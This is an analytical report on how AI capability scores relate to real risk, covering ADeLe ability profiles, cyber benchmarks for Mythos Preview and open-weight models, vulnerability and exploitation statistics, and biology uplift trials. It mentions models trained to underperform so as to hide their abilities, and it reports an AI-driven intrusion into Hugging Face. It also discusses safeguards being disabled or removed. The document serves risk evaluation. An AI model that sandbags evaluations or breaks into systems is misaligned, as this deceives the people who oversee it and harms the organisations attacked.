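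Differences in test difficulty can also explain why some studies conclude that AI models can reason and others that they cannot. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the studies used tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities.

### Why factor studies disagree

The ADeLe Team gives two reasons why some researchers find one general factor in AI scores and others find two or three. First, the results depend on which models are in the data, because factor analysis can only detect abilities on which models differ. If every model can read English fluently, reading will not appear as a factor, even if every task depends on it. The same is true of an ability that no model has. The abilities on which models differ also change as developers release new models.

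The factors also depend on the choice of benchmarks, since an ability that no benchmark tests cannot become a factor. The team says Epoch AI's analysis, for example, used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

Krakauer found that the first component shrank in newer models, which fits the first explanation. But the result also depends on analysts' rules for counting factors, as Zhu pointed out. Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still perform unevenly, because even a dominant factor leaves some variance unexplained. The team therefore goes too far in calling these two beliefs inconsistent.

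ADeLe avoids some of these problems because the researchers chose the abilities in advance, drawing on studies of people, animals and machines. But if nobody has written a scale for an ability, such as finding flaws in software, that ability will not appear in the profile either.

### Ratings by a language model and overlapping scales

Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings on 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. They settled on ratings after discussing their larger disagreements, then compared these with GPT-4o's. The average agreement was 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. This is reassuring for ordinary questions, but the raters had worked on the study, so outsiders might agree less with GPT-4o. The raters also admitted that some of the hardest questions were beyond their expertise, which are where an independent check matters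 most.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings might reflect its own weaknesses as well as the difficulty of the questions. It was the most predictable model on familiar tasks, with a ranking accuracy of 0.882. However, Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable, at 0.870, so any such effect is probably small.

Another problem is that the scales overlap. Two pairs had correlations above 0.8, and both pairs included the scale for learning and abstraction. A random forest can still predict well from overlapping ratings, but an ability profile becomes harder to interpret. A question rated 4 for both science and reasoning counts towards both curves, so a model that fails it for lack of knowledge also appears weaker at reasoning. A specialised model may therefore look more evenly skilled than it is.

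### Dangerous tasks and propensities

Zhou and colleagues did not test ADeLe on hacking or weapons development. The closest tasks came from an ordinary chemistry benchmark and included designing molecules and finding ways to synthesise them. The gap matters because a proposal for deciding which models count as a systemic risk under European Union law uses ADeLe.

Rating dangerous tasks could be difficult. GPT-4o failed to rate a few of the ordinary questions, in some cases because OpenAI's filters flagged them, and it would probably refuse to rate far more questions about weapons. The researchers also warn that a developer could use the public scales to hide a model's abilities by training it to fail in a believable pattern.

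Even accurate forecasts for single questions would leave a lot of uncertainty about a long operation. If an attack has ten independent steps and the predicted success rate is 90% for each, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the true rate is 86%, the chance is 22%. That 4-point difference is about the size of the average calibration error on new benchmarks. Even completing every step might not cause harm, because the target might detect the attack or have backups.

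*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with ADeLe's, extends the method to propensities. Unlike an ability, a propensity can be too strong for a task as well as too weak. The paper gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500. The paper therefore gives each task a lower and an upper limit for a propensity and multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising around the lower limit and one falling around the upper.

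They developed scales for risk aversion, extraversion, answering beyond one's knowledge, and preferring red to blue. They then tested whether rating questions on the first three scales as well as the 18 ADeLe scales improved predictions for 12 models on six existing benchmarks. When the predictor had been trained on the same benchmarks, ranking accuracy rose by 0.0015, which was not statistically significant. On new benchmarks, it rose by 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models.

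That gain is small, and it came from rating the questions in more detail, since the predictor had no measurements of the models' propensities. The study did not cover deception, sabotage or willingness to help an attacker. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when models carry out long tasks or interact with people, but they leave testing this to future work.

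## Cyber capability: Claude Mythos Preview and open-weight models

Neither the Oxford studies nor the main ADeLe experiments covered hacking. Claude Mythos Preview is a better case for comparing overall and domain scores. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar one.

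General and cyber scores gave different impressions of Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers can also compare the scores with public records of software flaws and attacks, although only the attack records come close to measuring harm.

### A general score near the trend and a cyber score above it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, read the general ECI as showing that Mythos Preview was near the existing trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) uses a separate cyber index and estimates that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

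Both readings can be right, because the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. Even if it contained some, a jump in one domain would barely move it. At the general index's pace of 14 points a year, 7 months of progress is about 8 points. If cyber tests made up a twentieth of a composite's weight, a model 8 points ahead in cyber and average elsewhere would be only 0.4 points ahead overall, well within the margin of error. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own domain.

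To build the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI first re-estimated the whole index with cyber benchmarks added, which put those benchmarks on the same scale as the others. It then calculated each model's cyber score the same way as its mathematics and software sub-scores. The June analysis used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a software vulnerability. Only one is explicitly about defence.

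Some developers and testers score these benchmarks by counting only the first attempt at each task, while others give credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt would score 20% under the first rule and 97% under the second. Giving each benchmark its own difficulty compensates for this difference if every model took that benchmark under the same rule.

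Some benchmarks also contain impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 software flaws, but its designers estimated that only 60 to 70% allow the result the benchmark requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score, so a model that succeeded on 292 would get 50% instead of 33%. Epoch AI found that the exact ceiling made little difference as long as it was at least 50% of the flaws.

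A lead measured in months also depends on the trend it is measured against. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. This supports Epoch AI's finding with a different kind of measurement, but UK AISI considers it unclear whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend. If they do, Mythos Preview's lead will look smaller against the new trend than against the old one.

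Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without catastrophe. Epoch AI attributes part of this disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's participants received a much stronger one in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks used to compare them, and newer, harder benchmarks showed the gap. Two versions of a model with the same name can therefore have quite different cyber scores, and Epoch AI's documentation lists no general ECI for the early version.

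### Exploiting flaws

A cyber score combines at least two skills: finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and developing exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of those weaknesses. An attacker needs both, but the evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance is much stronger for developing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator of AI models, provides an independent check. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results for three closed American models on two cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench measures how powerful an exploit a model can develop when given a known flaw. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult puzzles from a hacking education platform.

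| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 41% | 38% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 66% | 71% | 48% |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench is about ten times its standard error. GPT-5.5 leads on the puzzles by only about 1.3 times the standard error, so the two models may be equally good at them. A buyer or regulator who saw only a single cyber score for each model could not tell that Mythos Preview has a clear lead on ExploitBench but not on the puzzles. The Cyber ECI is a sub-score within the whole suite, but it also combines narrower skills, so it can hide differences between them just as the general index hides differences between domains.

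ExploitBench covers only 41 security flaws, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so a lead on it might not carry over to other software. Epoch AI's analysis reduces this worry because it shows that Mythos Preview also made large gains on ExploitGym, which covers other kinds of program, and on UK AISI's simulated networks.

Anthropic's own tests support this. According to the security company Intel 471, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and validated more than 500 flaws in open-source software. When Anthropic asked it to produce working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times under similar conditions. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, so the biggest change was in the ability to exploit them.

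Anthropic attributes the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than to training specifically for cyber. This fits Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives many skills. It is harder to reconcile with Marcus's reading of the general index, unless a modest general improvement can greatly improve a model's ability to produce exploits. That is possible when a task has many steps and a single failure ruins the result. With eight independent steps, raising the success rate on each from 70% to 90% raises the chance of completing all eight from 6% to 43%. A general score would then rise smoothly while success at the whole task rose abruptly. If this is what happened, the general score did reflect the relevant ability, but a safety team would still have needed the cyber tests to know when that ability was enough to produce a working exploit.

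### Finding flaws

Benchmarks provide less evidence about how well models discover flaws. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that measured discovery and was still hard enough to separate the best models. The closest substitute was a private Anthropic benchmark that tests finding and exploiting a flaw together, with causing a crash as the lowest level of success. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 77% of cases, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Mythos 5.

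Epoch AI also collected reports from companies that had used the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared it to an elite security researcher but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs for one version of Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic and Mozilla had used Opus 4.6 to identify 112 issues in Firefox in two weeks. These numbers do not isolate the effect of the new model, because Mozilla also built new software to run the search and used Opus 4.6 alongside Mythos Preview. The companies in Project Glasswing were not neutral judges, because they were Anthropic's partners and received free use of the model.

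Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and his team had already searched the code with several AI scanners, so there may have been little left for even a much better tool to find. The result suggests that earlier AI tools were already good at this kind of search, but it doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview would be on less thoroughly searched code.

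The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic highlighted Mythos Preview for finding. Recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding an unknown one in a large program, so this too is only partial evidence against a jump in capability.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges more accurately which flaws are serious. This partly follows from its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Later models seem to have widened the range of flaws that AI can find. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed. Astra is also the first model that OpenAI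 (2026) rated Critical for cyber capability.

### Serious flaws disclosed after April

If models had become much better at finding software flaws, or if people were using them much more for this, public records should show it. Software companies and researchers publish flaws in a shared catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts the entries from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. A flaw counts as serious if its severity is rated at least 7 out of 10, usually by the organisation itself.

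Serious disclosures from these organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the announcement. Epoch AI (2026) later revised June to about 1,550 and counted about 2,500 in July. It also raised the pre-announcement record from roughly 440 to roughly 490, because organisations keep adding and changing severity ratings after publication. June was a little over three times the revised record, and July was about five times.

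Part of the increase in the whole catalogue comes from two large cataloguers adding old records, according to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which expects about 66,000 entries in 2026. This should affect Epoch AI's series much less, since neither cataloguer is among its 21 organisations. Other noise remains. For example, when the Linux project began issuing its own entries in 2024, it added thousands for bugs it had already fixed.

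Increased spending on searches is the strongest alternative to the explanation that the model itself was a breakthrough. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 of computing, increasing the budget from $1 million to $4 million would raise the number of flaws found from 100 to as many as 400. A new model that was four times as efficient would produce the same increase on the old budget. These cases would look the same in the disclosure data. A fair test would give both models the same budget and the same unsearched code, then compare the number of real flaws they found.

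The timing does not settle the question either, because the stronger model and the larger budget arrived together. Disclosures also lag behind discovery. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 23,019 candidate flaws, but its reviewers had confirmed only 1,726 and software maintainers had repaired only 97, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). When a model produces findings faster than people can check them, the number of disclosures depends on people's capacity to check them as well as on the model's ability.

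The disclosures give limited support for using a cyber score over a general one. They rose sharply when a model with an unusually high cyber score came into use, while the general index showed little that was unusual. However, Epoch AI calculated the cyber index in June, when the first two months of the rise were already visible, so the index did not forecast it. The disclosures also measure the discovery of flaws, while the index mostly measures the ability to exploit them. Nor is a disclosed flaw itself a harm, since a company that finds and repairs a weakness before anyone attacks it has made its users safer.

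### Attacks rose more slowly than disclosures

Records of flaws that attackers have actually exploited are a better measure of harm. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) analyses records kept by VulnCheck, a security company. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, published figures for the second quarter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the period to August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives Google's monthly averages.

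| Source | Comparison | Disclosed flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |
| Rapid7 | Second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025 | Serious flaws doubled | Roughly steady, at 40 |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on Google's data | January to August 2026 with 2025 | Doubled between January and August 2026 | Up from 10.5 to 18 a month |

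The counts differ so much because each organisation uses its own sources and inclusion rules. Two of the three show disclosures growing much faster than attacks, or attacks not growing at all, while Google's data show a substantial rise in attacks as well as disclosures. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that attackers had used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

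In VulnCheck's data, attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws discovered by AI than other flaws. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws discovered by AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. Only 126 catalogue entries came from findings Anthropic reported through Project Glasswing, and attackers had exploited one of them. Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence. But these figures cover only flaws that defenders had found and published, and don't measure whether attackers were using AI themselves. Attackers also often begin to exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

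In Garrity's analysis, the median time between the publication of a flaw and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers attribute most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public, and think attackers may be using AI to turn published information into exploits faster. This would match the benchmark results, in which models have improved most clearly at developing exploits for known flaws. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and Mythos Preview was not generally available to attackers.

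Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two on critical infrastructure. Neither report gives enough information to calculate a rate, and agencies may be finding more of these attacks partly because they have started looking for them.

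According to the British agency, the attackers combined software written for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency thought basic security measures could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A benchmark on which only the most capable models can develop an exploit measures a different ability, and the models the attackers used may have had quite ordinary scores on it.

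The July attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model combined at least three previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. The attack required high cyber capability, and Epoch AI argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that such models could carry it out. A score for hard exploits therefore seems more relevant to rare attacks by the strongest models than to the total number of attacks.

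### How far behind are open-weight models?

Users can run an open-weight model without the developer's supervision. If attackers rely on cheap open models, the gap between those models and the best closed ones matters. CAISI expresses this gap as a lag, the time since the release of an earlier American model with about the same score.

CAISI (2026) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about 8 months behind overall. CAISI's method resembles the ECI's, but it uses individual questions where possible and assumes that they all separate strong models from weak ones equally well. It also gives equal weight to five domains, including cyber, so a lead in hacking would affect CAISI's overall score much more than it would affect the general ECI.

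On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

The lag depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its test suite in advance and included non-public tests, which reduced the chance that DeepSeek had trained on the tests or chosen them because its model did well on them.

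CAISI did not report a separate cyber lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It reported one cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which the model scored 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 32% was an estimate from part of the test. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within 4 points of GPT-5.5 on every benchmark, but those tests were nearly saturated and could not have shown a large gap. The results therefore do not prove that the model lagged further in cyber than in mathematics.

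CAISI estimated how far GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was behind the frontier both overall and in cyber. Overall, it was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about 6 months behind. In cyber, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so it was about 4 months behind. Someone who used the overall score to judge the danger from hacking would have underestimated how close the model was to the frontier. The 2-month difference is uncertain, though, because a lag found by matching a model to an earlier release can only be as precise as the gaps between releases, and each underlying score has a margin of error.

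The third comparison includes no estimate of overall capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI could test the model on only a few cyber tasks because of how the company hosted it. They estimated its cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was larger than for the other models.

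| Open-weight model | Overall | Cyber | Tests behind the cyber estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | No estimate in months | One set of puzzles |
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months behind | About 4 months behind | ExploitBench, puzzles and two older benchmarks |
| Kimi K3 | No estimate | Above GLM-5.2, well below the leading American models | ExploitBench |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never reached the highest level of exploit, which the most capable models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also had it attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. One success in ten is weak evidence about the true rate, which could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but it shows that Kimi K3 can carry out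 a long operation, which its ExploitBench score alone would not have suggested. The institutes caution that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target.

### Lags, safeguards and access

UK AISI has separately estimated that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber, depending on the type of task. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading model can, and one 7 months behind, about a third as long. A single figure for the cyber lag would leave out this difference between types of task.

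Analysts can use the lag to estimate when attackers will have an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview. Adding 4 to 7 months to April 2026 gives August to November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the trend, they will take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, which gives March to June 2027. Analysts therefore have to decide whether to apply the lag to the trend or to Mythos Preview, a choice that shifts the forecast by about 7 months.

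Capability tests also leave out restrictions that matter to an attacker. CAISI tested the American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure their full capabilities. The public gets versions with these safeguards on. In separate tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to work on exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks. Refusals offer limited protection in an open-weight model anyway, because users can modify the model to remove them. For someone without special access, the practical gap between open and closed models may therefore be smaller than the measured lag, or even reversed.

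### Turning cyber scores into probabilities of harm

In 2025, SaferAI, a Paris-based non-profit, tried to connect cyber scores to harm through expert judgement. In a pilot study, it gave experts information from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and asked them to use it to estimate probabilities in an attack scenario. This approach makes the assumptions linking a test result to harm explicit, so other people can dispute each one separately.

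An invented example shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the experts who make it. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and 5% succeed, which gives 50 successful attacks. One expert thinks a model that solves half of Cybench would raise the success rate to 8%, and another thinks it would raise it to 6%. The same benchmark score then implies either 30 or 10 additional successful attacks. If the model also makes attacks so cheap that the number of attempts doubles, the second expert's estimate rises to 2,000 × 6% = 120 successful attacks, or 70 more than before. The increase in attempts now matters more than the disagreement about the success rate, and Cybench does not measure the number of attempts. The British agency's account of cheap, persistent attacks on familiar weaknesses suggests that such an increase is a realistic concern.

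Cybench is also now so easy that Mythos Preview solves nearly all of it. A mapping from Cybench scores to probabilities would therefore make Mythos Preview and any stronger model look almost equally dangerous. The experts would have to extend their estimates to a harder benchmark, and their judgements about Cybench would not automatically apply to it.

Agreement among experts also can't show that their probabilities are accurate, since they may share the same mistaken assumptions. To test those probabilities, SaferAI would need forecasts made before a model's release and records of the attacks that followed. The records would have to identify which attacks involved AI and which model the attackers used, and the existing counts of exploited flaws include neither detail.

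## Biology: expert-level test scores and a laboratory trial

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to compare them with models' scores, as they have begun to do with cyberattacks. Researchers can still measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model's help. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site measured it with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. By then the best models were outscoring most virologists on a test of practical virology, so the trial helps to show whether a high domain score means that people can do more with a model.

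### What the biology tests measure

The simplest biology tests cover facts. The Virology Capabilities Test also covers how to carry out laboratory methods and fix failed experiments. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a test of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers similar skills for organisms that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons.

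Two scores on the virology test may not be comparable. The Beam report used only the questions without images, which left out 172 of the 279 questions in the full set.

Other tests concern protocols, the written procedures for experiments. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), models did fairly well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse on tasks that needed an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to check models' plans for assembling DNA, and notes that this does not measure whether the plans improve results in a real laboratory. Some recent tests use records from real laboratories. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) asked five current models to choose the next step in 20 real research projects, and the best met about 41% of the marking criteria.

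*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better on the virology test than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialisms. The experts averaged only 22%, partly because the marking is strict. In the format Zhang and colleagues describe, each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones and no others. With five statements, someone who judges each correctly 74% of the time gets 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right. At 85% per statement, the score doubles to 44%. A model can therefore score twice as high as an expert while being only moderately better at judging single statements.

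### Do biology scores follow general capability?

Little published evidence shows how closely biology scores follow a composite score. Writing for METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the trial says in a footnote that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains, but gives no figure. The four-skill version of the ECI is consistent with this, since it grouped two benchmarks of weapons-relevant knowledge with ordinary science questions. If the correlation is as high as these hints suggest, a composite would predict most of the differences between general-purpose models on biology tests.

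This would not hold for specialised models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such a model would probably score poorly on a composite test of mathematics, coding and reading, however capable it was in biology.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

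*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After the participants had four hours of training in using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were off.

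The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three of these (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core series that served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave the goal of each task but no method, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

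Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (80% versus 63%). The model group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

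### What nine successes can show

With only nine successes, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Two more successes in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making novices anything from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

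Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial would probably have missed a sizeable effect. It would have had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts. The median prediction was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but there were only 17 of them. If the true rate with models were 27%, about 21 people in the model group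 should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer succeeding would have been about one in a million. The trial therefore refutes the success rate the forecasters predicted with models. It does not refute their prediction that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, because that ratio lies inside the trial's interval.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in an unplanned Bayesian analysis. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of people complete a task with the internet alone, this would mean 43% complete it with a model, with an interval from 22% to 79%. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The most likely reading is that models help modestly, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a doubling of the chance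 of success.

A low success rate is also only partly reassuring, because if 1,000 people made the same attempt, a 5% success rate would still mean 50 successes. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks, and never had to join the steps into one continuous project, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably succeed less often.

### Larger gains on a computer

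Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices who answered biology questions and wrote code, without any laboratory work. Participants assigned to work with models could use many of those from the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. The study covered eight tests, with time limits of up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Their headline result, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, making it about 3.5 times as high. This ratio is fairer to compare with the trial's 1.42.

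| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 17% | 78% | Not reported |
| A long virology design task | 58% | 53% | Not reported |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert results, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. Models helped on every test except the long design task. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they gave both groups the scientific paper that described the solution, so the internet group did not have to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, which makes its result harder to interpret.

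The gains on the written tests come from ten of the 57 participants. These ten had no science background and answered all of the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 did the coding and design tasks. Ten people can answer enough questions to show that models helped them, but they are a small sample for drawing conclusions about other novices.

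### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the models' age cannot explain the gap. Safeguards do not explain it either. They were off in the laboratory trial, and in the computer study nearly 90% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

The difference in what the two studies measured is a more promising explanation. The computer study measured correct answers on a test that models could already do well on, so a participant could succeed by copying the model's answer. About 80% of participants with models said they had obtained direct answers to key questions. This kind of uplift study therefore partly measures the model's own benchmark performance again. In the laboratory, participants had to produce living cells or correctly assembled DNA, and a single mistake could ruin several days' work. The main outcome also required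 success at three tasks in a row, so it gave no credit for the partial progress that models seem to have helped with.

A lack of tacit skill may also be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Tacit skill is the know-how that comes from practice and demonstration, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques performed. However, Hong and colleagues had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because it requires tacit skill, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Models also helped most clearly on that task.

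Some failures had nothing to do with manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, examined a planning step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 participants with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options, only some of which were right. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

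So 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded, compared with 20% of all who requested materials. Better advice might not have doubled the number of successes, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, in the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice at this step. The reanalysis covers only the model group, so it does not show whether people using the internet alone planned any better.

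How people used the models also mattered. In the computer study, models working alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, while novices using them scored 25%, so the novices must often have failed to ask for the right thing or rejected good advice. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage.

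Hong and colleagues point out that experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language. An expert can give a model the right details and notice a bad reply, while a novice may be unable to do either. By this argument, a virology score might predict uplift better for trained biologists than for novices. METR's post calls for trials with expert teams, who may be more dangerous, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success at new research is harder to define.

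### Newer models and newer tests

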